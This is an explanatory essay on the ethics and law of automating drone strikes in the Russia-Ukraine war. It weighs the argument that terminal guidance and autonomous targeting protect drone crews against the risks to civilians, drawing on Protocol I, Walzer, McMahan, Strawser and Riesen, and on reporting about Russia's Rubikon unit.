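# Automated drone strikes and the argument from protecting soldiers

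## Drone crews, the terminal phase and the rules on harming civilians

A drone strike is an attack from an aircraft with nobody on board. Some drones fire a missile and fly home, while others carry an explosive into the target and are destroyed in the blast. Until recently, a person did all the steering and chose every target by remote control. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have used software for part of this work. Many small drones now fly the last few hundred metres of an attack by themselves, and a few models also choose what to hit.

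One moral defence of automating drone strikes is that it helps keep a military's own personnel safe, an aim known as force protection. A drone that needs less human attention should leave fewer soldiers within reach of enemy fire. Critics reply that this shifts the danger to civilians near the target, who have no way to contest how a machine classifies them.

### Two kinds of drone crew

A drone operator, who flies the aircraft or directs its weapon, nearly always works in a crew, and crews work at very different distances from the fighting. The crews of large aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper sit furthest away. A pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and the targeting laser, may sit side by side at a base in Nevada while the aircraft circles over another continent. A satellite link carries their commands out and the video back. The aircraft can stay up for most of a day,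 so the crew may watch one house for hours, with analysts and a commander on the line, before anyone decides whether to strike. People under the aircraft cannot shoot back at the crew, who drive home when their shift ends.

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors and an explosive charge, that its pilot flies using live video from its camera. The pilot wears video goggles, while one or two colleagues prepare the drones and follow the map. They work from a cellar or a dugout, often only a few kilometres from the front, where the enemy targets them with counterfire (fire aimed at those who launched or control an attack). A flight lasts minutes, and the drone does not come back. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington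 think tank CSIS. Small FPVs are among the types its forces use most. The new automation is mainly in these drones and in somewhat larger one-way attack drones.

### A strike from start to finish

Near the front in Ukraine, a strike usually begins when a crew with a reconnaissance drone spots something, perhaps a truck under trees. Someone then has to work out whether the truck is a lawful target, who else is nearby, and whether it is worth a drone. The FPV crew launches, and the pilot flies the approach. The last part of the attack, from fixing on a target to impact, is called the terminal phase. Litnarovych (2026), citing the British outlet Forces News, put it at the final several hundred metres. After the impact, a crew uses another drone's camera to see whether the strike hit and whom it hit.

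A Reaper crew goes through the same stages, except that "launching" means firing a missile from an aircraft that took off hours earlier. If the missile is laser-guided, the sensor operator holds the beam on the target while the missile is in the air. If a child walks into view, the crew can still move the beam to open ground for a few seconds of the missile's flight.

The level of automation determines how much of this a person still does. Under remote control, a human steers the drone all the way to the target. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone to a target a human has chosen. With autonomous target selection, the machine chooses what to strike, within limits that people set before launch. The US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon, which the CSIS study quotes, covers only this last level. It describes a system that, once activated, can "select and engage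 targets without further human intervention".

| Stage | Remote control | Terminal guidance | Autonomous target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | People find a particular target | People find a particular target | People name an area and types of target; software finds the particular one later |
| Deciding | A person approves that target | A person approves that target | A person approves the area and the types |
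| Launching | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| Approach | Pilot steers | Pilot steers, then marks the target on the screen | Software steers and searches |
| Terminal phase | Pilot steers and can turn away | Software steers; the pilot can step in only if the design allows it and the link still works | Software picks the target and steers; with no link, nobody can step in |
| Impact | Pilot watches until the picture cuts out | Pilot may already have lost the picture | Possibly nobody is watching |
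| Checking the result | Crew looks through another drone | Crew looks through another drone | Crew learns the result only if it sends another drone |

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) illustrates the middle column with a demonstration its reporter watched outside Kyiv. A test pilot for The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, flew an unarmed drone towards an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car on his screen, saw a red flash that meant the software had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the moving car. On this model, the software takes over for about the last 500 metres. The company's head of testing stressed that humans select the target, as the pilot did in this demonstration.

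The levels are less distinct than they appear in the table. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that this kind of image-recognition software allows a drone to navigate, fly to a target or choose one. A human may choose a site and leave the exact aim point to the machine. Whether that counts as choosing the target depends on how much of the moral decision lay in choosing the site and how much in choosing the aim point.

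### Why the last few hundred metres came first

Armies automate the terminal phase mainly because of problems with radio. A small drone easily loses its signal as it drops towards the ground, and armies jam the frequencies that drones use. The pilot's picture therefore tends to fail in the final seconds, when steering matters most. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) traces Ukraine's interest in machine vision to drones not reaching their targets because they lost contact with the operator. A drone that can keep track of the target's image no longer needs the link for the last stretch.

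Following an object that a person has already marked is also a narrow task, and it takes far less computing power than working out which objects in a landscape are legitimate targets. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compared this to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years.

Early versions worked badly. The Institute for the Study of War described footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. As late as May 2025, one Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw". The gains look large, but the figures come from people with a stake in them. CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and drone makers, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent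 that preliminary results from one brigade using his products showed a similar rise, from 20 to 80 percent. Neither figure measures who else was near the target. A higher hit rate means the drone reaches the target the pilot marked more often, but the pilot may have marked the wrong one.

### What is in service in 2026 and what is on trial

Terminal guidance is now ordinary equipment. The newsletter Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 on FPVs and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones, and NPR reported that dozens of Ukrainian units fly The Fourth Law's model. In *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that soldiers have "task-level autonomy", in which software tracks, locks on and guides while people decide what to attack.

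Autonomous target selection is rarer, and accounts of it differ. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a later study than the one on Ukraine, concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a drone, the V2U, that selects targets without an operator. The evidence is indirect but substantial. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, and the drones' behaviour in flight was consistent with autonomy. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation into a Russian strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, reports that both countries are still testing fully autonomous targeting and use machine vision at scale only after an operator has picked the target.

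The two accounts are compatible because the testing takes place on the battlefield. Ukraine's best-known trial did too. According to InternetUA's *Ukraine Held a Test in Which Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Russian Soldiers* (2026), which relays reporting by *New Scientist* and *Ars Technica*, a Ukrainian manufacturer described quadcopters that flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The company's chief executive is the only source for this, and he presented it as a one-off. So "experimental" describes how many such drones there are and how settled the design is, and a drone described this way can still kill people.

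No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with no mandate to negotiate one, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*. The discussions will continue until 2028. The general law of war applies in the meantime.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most of the relevant law is in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Protocol I. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Three of its rules apply to every strike.

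Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Combatants are lawful targets even when they are asleep or retreating, but not when they are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The duty of distinction is hard for a machine to apply. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a human, but that nobody had solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian.

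The rule of proportionality covers civilian harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule sets no ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, and reasonable commanders can disagree about hard cases. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its legal casebook that an attack's lawfulness depends on the attacker's evaluation beforehand, not on the results. A strike may therefore have been illegal even if it killed no civilians, or legal even if it killed several, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge a strike from its aftermath.

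Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians even when the target is lawful and the expected harm is not excessive. The attacker must verify the target, choose means and timing that reduce the danger, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The duty covers what is feasible, which roughly means practically possible in the circumstances. The humanitarian organisation Diakonia explains that defenders have a matching duty to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. A drone crew that sets up in the cellar of an inhabited house puts the people around it at risk, and its commander must take that into account.

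Suppose a truck full of ammunition is parked outside a farmhouse. The truck is a lawful target and the house is not. If the crew expects the blast to kill the family inside, the rule of proportionality may forbid the strike, and the duty to take precautions may require the crew to wait until the truck drives off. Now suppose the truck is alone on the road when the drone launches, but a school bus pulls up beside it when the drone is 300 metres away. A pilot with a working link can steer the drone away. If the drone is under terminal guidance, the pilot may already have lost the link needed to do that. A drone that selects its own targets and has no link will break off the attack only if someone built it to recognise the bus and respond that way.

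At a round table in Sanremo, recorded in papers from the IIHL (2021), an institute for humanitarian law, one speaker described the duty of precaution as continuous, running up to the attack and sometimes through its execution. He added that it binds those who have both the authority and the practical ability to act on it. Once the link to the drone fails in the last seconds, no one in the crew has that ability. The duty then seems to fall more heavily on the decision to launch, so a commander who knows that nobody will be able to call the drone off has to be more certain beforehand about what it will hit.

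Lawyers disagree about whether a machine could carry out these duties itself. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) on the "Terminator" test argues that all three rules legally require human judgement, which fast data processing cannot replace. Other military lawyers say the rule on precautions requires a certain analysis, whoever or whatever performs it, so a sufficiently good machine could comply. Nobody has shown that current drones come close to that standard.

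### Liability to attack, and whether both sides may kill

The law determines whom soldiers may target, but philosophers also ask whom an attack wrongs. Someone is liable to attack if, through their role or conduct, they have lost the right not to be attacked. A conscript may be liable even if he deserves no harm, and in that case the soldier who shoots him does not wrong him. A farmer killed in a lawful, proportionate strike was not liable. The attacker overrode her rights for the sake of something supposedly more important, which needs a much stronger justification than killing someone who is liable.

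Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers on both sides become liable to attack because they are dangerous to others. They mostly fight under orders in wars started by political leaders, are often conscripts, and usually believe their own side is in the right. Soldiers therefore have an equal right to kill one another, whichever side has the just cause. This view, known as the moral equality of combatants, matches the law.

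In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan rejected the idea that people lose their rights merely by posing a threat. A police officer who draws a gun on a murderer in mid-attack threatens him, but he gains no right to shoot her. McMahan argued that people lose their rights when they are responsible for a threat of *unjust* harm. Soldiers who defend their country against aggression therefore keep their rights, and the aggressor's soldiers wrong them by killing them. Ignorance and conscription may excuse the aggressor's soldiers, but they don't make the killing permissible.

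Seth Lazar has raised a serious objection to McMahan's view. Many soldiers on an unjust side bear very little responsibility, because they never fire effectively or had no real choice about being there. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, then many civilians who paid taxes or voted for the war look liable too. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, then many enemy soldiers are not liable, and even a just war involves killing large numbers of people who have kept their rights. McMahan's defenders can answer that most civilians contribute too little for killing them to be proportionate, but they must then explain why soldiers who contribute hardly more are liable.

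McMahan does not want the law to follow his moral theory, at least for now. Nearly every army believes its cause is just, and no court can settle the matter during the fighting. A rule that gave extra permissions to the just side would in practice give them to every side. The preamble to Protocol I therefore requires the same protections whatever cause each party claims.

The dispute between Walzer and McMahan affects the moral case for protecting drone crews. If Walzer is right, FPV pilots on both sides are doing a permissible job and have an equal claim to do it more safely. McMahan's view implies that a pilot whose side has no just cause acts wrongly when he attacks the defenders, however safe he is while doing it. That pilot still has good reason to want to live, but his commanders would protect him most reliably by no longer sending him to fight.

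## The argument from force protection, premise by premise

The best-known version of the argument is "Moral Predators", a 2010 article by Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher and Air Force veteran. Strawser concludes that a military with a just cause has a duty to use drones. He told UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* that he had started out "ethically suspicious" of them and that his conclusion surprised him.

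Strawser starts from his principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. When X orders Y to accomplish a good goal, X must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice or make the world worse. The means must also not expose Y to "potentially lethal risk", unless taking the risk helps to achieve the goal in some way that no safer means could. An officer may therefore send soldiers into a building under fire if nothing else will free the hostages inside.

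Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, compares this to bomb disposal. It would be wrong for a police department to send a person to defuse a bomb when it has a robot that can do the job. The comparison is persuasive partly because the robot puts nobody else in danger. If the robot were more likely than a person to set off the bomb in a busy street, the department would have to weigh the officer's life against those of passers-by.

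Strawser concludes that in any just action, a military that can replace crewed aircraft with drones "without a significant loss of capability" is morally obliged to do so. The philosopher Erich Riesen quotes this conclusion in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

That duty has several conditions. The goal has to be good, so a commander fighting an unjust war cannot appeal to the principle. Strawser's examples of just use, as UConn Today reported them, were Poland resisting the German invasion and Kuwait resisting the Iraqi one. He was much more critical of the CIA's drone strikes on suspected militants. "Other things being equal" means that the principle applies only when the options do not differ in some other morally important way. Strong enough opposing reasons can also override it. According to *Review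 of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), on the blog The Other Side of History, he conceded that militaries should not use drones if studies proved that doing so made it harder to win over local people.

### The argument for automating the terminal phase

A pilot who moves from a cockpit over enemy territory to a chair in Nevada escapes nearly all the danger of being shot down. Automating the terminal phase is a change from one uncrewed aircraft to another, and the pilot is already on the ground. Any further protection has to come from somewhere else. The argument for automation can be set out like this:

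1. Drone operators face lethal risk.
2. Automating the terminal phase lowers that risk.
3. No other means lowers it as well at less moral cost.
4. Commanders owe their soldiers this protection.
5. Automating the terminal phase wrongs nobody else.

Commanders ought to automate the terminal phase if all five premises are true, the cause is just, and the drones work as well as before.

Not all drone operators face much lethal risk. Riesen raises this difficulty himself when he asks whether anything could be safer than bombing the enemy from a bunker in Nevada. A Reaper crew there has almost no lethal risk left to remove. The argument is much stronger for the small drones that now carry most of the new software, because an FPV crew in a cellar a few kilometres from the front is in considerable danger.

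Automation leaves the crew in the cellar, so it would have to lower their risk in some other way, perhaps by raising the hit rate. Suppose that 20 percent of a crew's drones hit their targets under remote control and 80 percent hit with terminal guidance, as one manufacturer has reported. On average, the crew needs 1.25 launches per hit instead of five. If every launch is equally dangerous, the danger per hit falls by three quarters. But a crew that launches as many drones a day as before faces the same daily danger and hits more targets. Its members become safer only if the army uses some of the improvement to launch less often, shorten shifts or move crews further back.

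Armies can also protect a crew by digging better shelters, putting the antenna well away from the people, or connecting the drone to its pilot by a long optical fibre. Radio jammers cannot cut that link, so the pilot can steer until impact. Fibre has drawbacks, such as weight and the risk of snagging. Still, if it protects a crew nearly as well as automation does and leaves a person in control, a commander has a reason to prefer it.

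Burgoon (2018), in *Weapons of Automated Destruction and the Moral Duty to Protect Warfighters*, applies Strawser's principle to weapons that fire without human approval. In one of his examples, a soldier in urban fighting breaks open a door and then stands unprotected in the doorway. Burgoon would send in an autonomous machine instead. But a remotely controlled machine would also spare the soldier, provided its communications link held. The soldier is safer because he is not in the doorway, whether a person or a computer decides to fire.

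Commanders can also decide not to attack. Olsthoorn observes that drones might kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft in the same circumstances, but that they kill more than using no force at all. Comparing two ways of carrying out a strike assumes that the strike itself is justified.

The premise that commanders owe soldiers protection is the least controversial. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, so those who give them take on responsibility for the dangers. Burgoon finds the principle in both the American and British manuals on the law of war. The military ethicist Peter Lee points to the Snatch Land Rover, a lightly armoured British vehicle in which roadside bombs killed soldiers in Iraq. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed relatives to pursue claims that the government had failed to protect the soldiers' lives, but it also warned against imposing unrealistic duties on people who plan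 and conduct military operations. A state can therefore owe its soldiers better equipment without owing them every device that might help.

A commander's duty to protect soldiers also does not show what the commander may do to other people. A father must protect his daughter from an oncoming car, but he may not push another child into its path to do so. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* criticises the Pentagon's policy on such weapons for never mentioning a "moral imperative" to use them to protect American troops. There may be such an imperative, but only if using them does not wrong someone else.

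"Wrongs nobody else" is a weaker requirement than "harms nobody else". Killing an enemy soldier who is liable to be attacked harms him without wronging him. But killing him does wrong him if he surrenders while the drone is 200 metres away, when a pilot with a working video feed could still spare him. Civilians are never liable, so for them the premise requires either that automation adds no risk or that any added risk is justified. Philosophers disagree about what would justify it. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015), for example, asks whether the technology redistributes risk fairly.

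Burgoon requires that drones that choose their own targets very rarely mistake civilians for fighters, even if this means missing many fighters. He imagines a machine that correctly identifies 90 percent of fighters and 99 percent of civilians. Among 1,000 people of whom 900 are fighters, it would mark 810 fighters and one civilian as targets. (Burgoon's own result is less favourable to the machine because he swaps its two error rates in the calculation.) In a town where only 100 of the 1,000 people are fighters, the same machine would mark 90 fighters and nine civilians, so one in eleven of its targets would be a civilian. Burgoon acknowledges that the danger grows with the civilian share of the population. The same software could therefore be acceptable in an evacuated trench line and unacceptable in a village a few kilometres away.

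### Permitted, required, or less costly overall

People draw three conclusions from the argument, and each needs different support: that automation is permitted, that it is required, and that it reduces the total harm war does to people.

The claim that automating a strike is permitted needs the least support. A commander may automate a justified strike if doing so wrongs nobody, even if the operators were never in danger. Whether automation is permitted therefore depends mostly on how it affects people outside the crew.

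Automation is *required* only if all five premises hold and the military loses no significant capability. If a fibre-optic drone protects the crew equally well and is morally no worse, automation is only one acceptable option. In Jenkins's careful summary of Strawser, drones *usually* reduce risk to soldiers and *usually* sacrifice no greater value, so using them is only *sometimes* obligatory. A commander would have to check whether both conditions hold in the present case.

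Total human cost covers deaths, injuries and lasting mental harm among a military's own soldiers, enemy soldiers and civilians on every side. Saving operators reduces one part of that total, but the rest can rise even when all five premises are true. Suppose 100 remotely controlled strikes kill four operators, 60 enemy soldiers and five civilians. With terminal guidance, 100 strikes kill two operators, 90 enemy soldiers and the same five civilians. The operators are safer, the civilians are no worse off and the enemy soldiers are all liable to attack. Nobody has been wronged, but deaths have risen from 69 to 97.

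If the army instead stopped after about 67 strikes, when it had killed as many enemy soldiers as before, total deaths would fall slightly. Whether total deaths fall therefore depends on how commanders use the more effective weapon, and the principle of unnecessary risk does not settle that.

A supporter might answer that killing enemy soldiers faster shortens the war. Olsthoorn sets out a version of this view, in which a more uneven war ends sooner. This may be true, but it needs separate evidence, and it is a weak argument when both armies have the same technology. The number of strikes or wars might also grow. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, warns that new technologies can make the use of force more likely even as they reduce the risk to individuals.

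Protecting operators still matters. A commander may have good reason to save two of his soldiers even if the total number of deaths rises, just as a defender may kill several aggressors to save one innocent person. But the commander should then justify automation by what he owes his soldiers, not by claiming that it makes war less deadly.

### Why Strawser stopped at remote control

Strawser did not think his argument extended to weapons that choose their own targets, but retellings sometimes omit this limit. A speaker in IEET's *The Ethics of A.I. on the Battlefield Are Less Clear-Cut* (2016) praised his paper but remembered its title as being about a moral requirement to deploy *autonomous* drones.

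"Moral Predators" considers the objection that remotely controlled drones will lead to autonomous ones, which would be impermissible. According to the *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"*, Strawser replied that nobody had shown that one must lead to the other. He said Western countries could keep developing drones that a human controls or supervises while banning independent autonomous weapons, and he recommended that they do so.

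He accepted that the principle of unnecessary risk counts in favour of autonomous weapons, but thought the objections to them were "sufficiently strong" to override it. One of his reasons, he told UConn Today, was that "you need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible." In later work with two co-authors, he added that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, but allowed that this objection could be outweighed if machines proved significantly better, morally, than human soldiers.

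It is less clear what his position implies for terminal guidance. A person picks the target, so there is a responsible human agent. However, Strawser claimed as an advantage of drones that crews could correct some of their missiles after launch, which is impossible with a "fire and forget" weapon. A drone that finishes its attack without a link lacks that advantage. The pilot of a jammed remote-controlled drone cannot correct it either, although that drone is also less likely to reach anyone.

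Riesen disagrees with Strawser about how far people should be removed from the process. He argues that if soldiers' safety is a strong reason to take pilots out of aircraft, it is also a reason to take people further out of the process, so anyone who accepts the first step should accept the second. He extends the principle to cover psychological and moral harm as well, because crews in Nevada already face so little lethal risk.

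His conclusion is also conditional. In the Blog of the APA essay, it covers only autonomous weapons that follow the laws of war, on average, at least as well as systems in which a human makes the decision. His journal article, *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise refers to weapons that can "reliably adhere to the laws of war", and it calls the obligations prima facie, meaning that other reasons could outweigh them. Riesen opposes a ban and wants research to continue, but he does not claim that using such weapons would be right all things considered.

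On moral judgement, he replies that an autonomous weapon carries out judgements that people made beforehand, for instance about what counts as surrender or how much civilian harm is acceptable. It doesn't have to work out what is right, as an artificial soldier would. He thinks testing is needed to show whether software can do this reliably, and that philosophers can't settle the question by reasoning alone. He also argues that responsibility doesn't disappear but falls on commanders, manufacturers and regulators, depending on what went wrong.

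The appeal to consistency works well against objections that apply equally to remotely controlled drones. Someone who accepts those drones cannot reject autonomous ones merely because they make fighting safer for one side. The appeal works less well against Strawser's main objection, because a human chooses each target of a remotely controlled drone. If that difference matters enough, Strawser can consistently accept remotely controlled drones and reject autonomous ones. To show that it doesn't, Riesen needs his account of responsibility to succeed on its own merits.

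The war in Ukraine strengthens Riesen's argument because FPV crews there face serious lethal risk, so it applies to them even without his extension to psychological and moral harm. But his condition about the laws of war is far from met if, as Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said, nobody has taught these drones to tell soldiers from civilians. For now, his argument supports developing drones that select human targets more than it supports using them near civilians.

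### Is there a legal duty to use drones?

A moral duty to use drones need not be a legal one. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, finds no treaty or customary rule in the law of war that obliges armies to use them. States have too little consistent practice to establish a custom. After the bombing campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999, most of the lawyers who studied precision-guided bombs had likewise concluded that no rule required their use.

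Gross nevertheless thinks the existing rule on precautions, which covers the choice of weapons, requires commanders to use available drones if they are more accurate and kill fewer civilians than the alternatives. He welcomes the protection drones give soldiers, but the legal duty he proposes is based on protecting civilians, so it would not arise if a drone saved its crew but killed as many civilians as the alternative.

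What is feasible depends on a country's resources, so the duty would be heavier for a rich military than for a poor one. Gross thinks a treaty with different rules for different countries is politically unrealistic, and would let the duty develop case by case through interpretation of existing law. He also accepts that drones are not always the best choice. Precision is unnecessary where there are no civilians, and in a dusty city an unguided helicopter cannon can be more accurate than a laser-guided missile.

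Several questions remain open in Gross's account. A duty to use drones might imply a duty to buy them, or even to share them with countries that have none. It might also lead some governments to avoid developing drones so that the duty would never apply to them. Gross asks whether an attacker must call off a strike if the enemy jams the radio link, or may turn to crewed aircraft and unguided bombs.

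Terminal guidance gives the attacker another option in that last case. On Gross's reasoning, however, the law would require an army to use it only if it spared civilians better than the feasible alternatives, and the reported hit rates cannot show that it does.

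## How exposed drone crews are, and what automation changes

FPV crews have always worked within range of enemy artillery. Since 2024 they have also faced Russian units that specifically look for drone crews. The best known is Rubikon, a drone warfare centre that Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, set up in August 2024.

### How drone crews became targets

Rubikon develops and buys drones, trains crews from other units, and sends its own detachments to the sectors that matter most to Russian commanders. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) says these detachments typically target drone teams and supply lines well behind the front. The centre grew from about 1,450 people at the end of March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, with authorisation for 9,000, and lowered its recruiting standards to grow that fast. A standard detachment now includes two teams that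 search for enemy radio signals.

The unit became known in Kursk, the Russian border region that Ukraine partly occupied in 2024. According to Euromaidan Press's *Leader of Russia's most elite drone unit identified* (2025), it concentrated its drones on short stretches of the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops there. It later targeted drone operators systematically, including those who fly from far behind the lines.

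Operators are valuable targets because they do so much of the damage and take so long to train. In Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot says that pilots are harder to replace than drones. "They are hunting us; we are hunting them," says a soldier in a drone unit in the Donetsk region in RFE/RL's *Drone Attacks Even The Odds For Ukrainian Frontline Units*.

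Rubikon also attacks the equipment that crews depend on. The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reports strikes on antennas and on terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian units use to communicate. Rubikon published 31 videos of strikes in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November. The videos suggest that the campaign grew very quickly during 2025, but they are a poor guide to how many pilots Rubikon has killed, because many show it shooting down drones and the newspaper could not verify them all.

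Ukraine hunts Russian crews in the same way. In *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*, Zoria (2026) reports a Ukrainian general's claim that his corps used drones "without limit" against every Rubikon position it found. In November 2026, Ukraine said it had struck four Russian drone control posts in one day, one of them Rubikon's. Russian losses were still unclear when Vivdych (2026) reported the strikes in *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*.

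### How many operators die

Neither army regularly publishes deaths by job, so outsiders cannot work out how likely an operator is to die in a year of service. The few public figures and claims conflict.

StrategyPage's *Morale* (March 2025) stated that Ukraine had lost "very few" drone operators because they worked from bunkers, but it gave no numbers. It said that drone teams suffered most of their losses when moving to a new bunker, and that resupplying them was the most dangerous job. The claim that few operators had been lost may well have been right when it appeared, because Rubikon still had fewer than 1,500 people that month, and the teams it had sent to Kursk did not move on until April, mainly to the Donetsk region.

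Later reports are much grimmer. Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026) mentions a Ukrainian brigade that reportedly lost 70 percent of its drone operators to Rubikon in a single week. Because this figure covers one unit's worst week and probably includes wounded as well as dead, it can't be turned into a rate for operators in general.

The most precise figure for deaths in a drone unit comes from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. In August 2026 he announced that 79 members of the 414th Brigade, the drone unit known as Magyar's Birds, had died in four and a half years of full-scale war. The Ukrainian news site Bigmir noted that he was almost the first commander of a service branch to publish such a number. The count covers all personnel, not only operators, and Brovdi did not say how many people had served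 in the brigade. If it averaged 1,000 people over the period, about 1.8 percent died each year, and if it averaged 3,000, about 0.6 percent did.

Brovdi compared these deaths with the 50,336 Russian casualties that the brigade says it has verified since July 2024, a ratio of 637 to one. That ratio includes wounded Russians but not the brigade's own wounded. Counting only the dead on both sides, it is about 367 to one. The brigade counted the Russian casualties itself, and the true ratio could be much lower. Even so, in a unit like this, a small change in how many people the drones kill would affect the total number of deaths more than saving every crew member would.

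The BBC found that casualty rates in Russia's drone forces were comparable to those in artillery units, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia sees first confirmed death of student recruited into 'low-risk' drone forces* (2026). The student, 23-year-old Valery Averin, died in a mortar attack in April 2026, two weeks after he finished training as a drone operator. Recruiters had advertised such posts as low-risk. The comparison with artillery may overstate the danger of flying drones, because Russia may be using some of its drone recruits as ordinary ground troops, a possibility raised in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia recruits drone operators but sends them to infantry, ISW says*.

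All this supports the premise that drone operators risk being killed, at least near the front. It does not show that their risk is unusually high for soldiers, and a crew in a good bunker is probably safer than the infantry ahead of it.

The contrast with a Reaper crew is still very large. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes a crew that kept a Reaper in the air for nearly ten minutes without power before a forced landing. The United States lost the aircraft, but the crew was not on board.

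### The parts of a crew's exposure

Drone crews are in danger before they reach their positions. By the end of 2025, according to a feature from 1619 Education, Ukrainian FPV crews were setting out almost a day before their shift. They drove to the safest point they could reach, loaded their equipment onto a small ground robot and walked the remaining 5 to 12 kilometres. The walk takes them through what soldiers call the kill zone, where drones can attack almost anything that moves. Myre (2026) reported in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* that the zone is about 10 to 20 miles wide on both sides of the line and that the vast majority of casualties occur there.

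Other people take the same risk to keep the crew supplied. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published an account of a soldier driving a pickup full of drones and explosives towards the front at night for one FPV crew. A crew that uses dozens of drones on a busy day needs many such trips.

Someone has to leave shelter to launch a drone. A reporter for the British broadcaster LBC watched a crew member sprint back and forth to arm each drone before the pilot launched it. The exposure lasts only a minute or so but recurs with every launch.

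Between launches the crew stays where it is, often for days. The charity Dignitas Ukraine says Russian aircraft drop guided bombs on suspected drone crew positions from more than 100 kilometres away. Ground troops can reach crews too. Days before the LBC reporter's visit, Russian troops broke through and Ukrainian drone pilots had to fight with rifles.

Steering a drone by radio also endangers the pilot, because the enemy can pick up the signals and trace them. Forces News reports that one of the largest parts of Rubikon's work is intercepting these signals and hunting down the people who send them. prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, which summarises an article in the *Financial Times*, says Rubikon's equipment can detect operators up to 10 kilometres from the front.

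Other things besides radio can give a crew away. In June 2026 Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps (2026) announced that it had destroyed several Russian drone sites, near places such as a café, a library and a children's shop, after analysing the enemy's activity. That activity could have been radio signals, but it could also have been vehicles, deliveries or people going in and out.

Finally, the crew has to leave its position. A reporter for The Washington Times (2026) left with a drone team in a truck, with rifles pointing out of the windows in case an FPV drone attacked. He called getting in and out of position "one of the riskier parts of the job", which agrees with what StrategyPage wrote a year earlier.

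### What each kind of automation removes

Some of these dangers depend on how the crew controls the drone, and others only on where the crew is. The table compares the two kinds of automation with two ways of keeping a pilot in control: flying the drone by optical fibre, and flying it from a safe distance over satellite internet.

| Part of the exposure | Terminal guidance | Autonomous target selection | Fibre-optic control | Satellite control |
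|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling in | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone for the pilot; remains for the launch crew |
| Launching | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone for the pilot; remains for the launch crew |
| Staying at the position | Remains | Shorter if the crew can leave after launching | Remains | Gone for the pilot; shorter for a launch crew that can leave |
| Detection through the control signal | Ends a few seconds sooner on each flight | Gone, unless the crew flies another drone to watch | Gone | Gone at the launch site if the crew there uses no other radio |
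| Leaving | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone for the pilot; remains for the launch crew |

Terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone at the end of its flight, does little to reduce the crew's exposure. If an FPV drone flies 10 kilometres at 20 metres per second, the flight takes 500 seconds. Software that takes over for the last 500 metres steers for only 25 seconds. The pilot still transmits for 95 percent of the flight, so the enemy has nearly as long to trace the signal as before.

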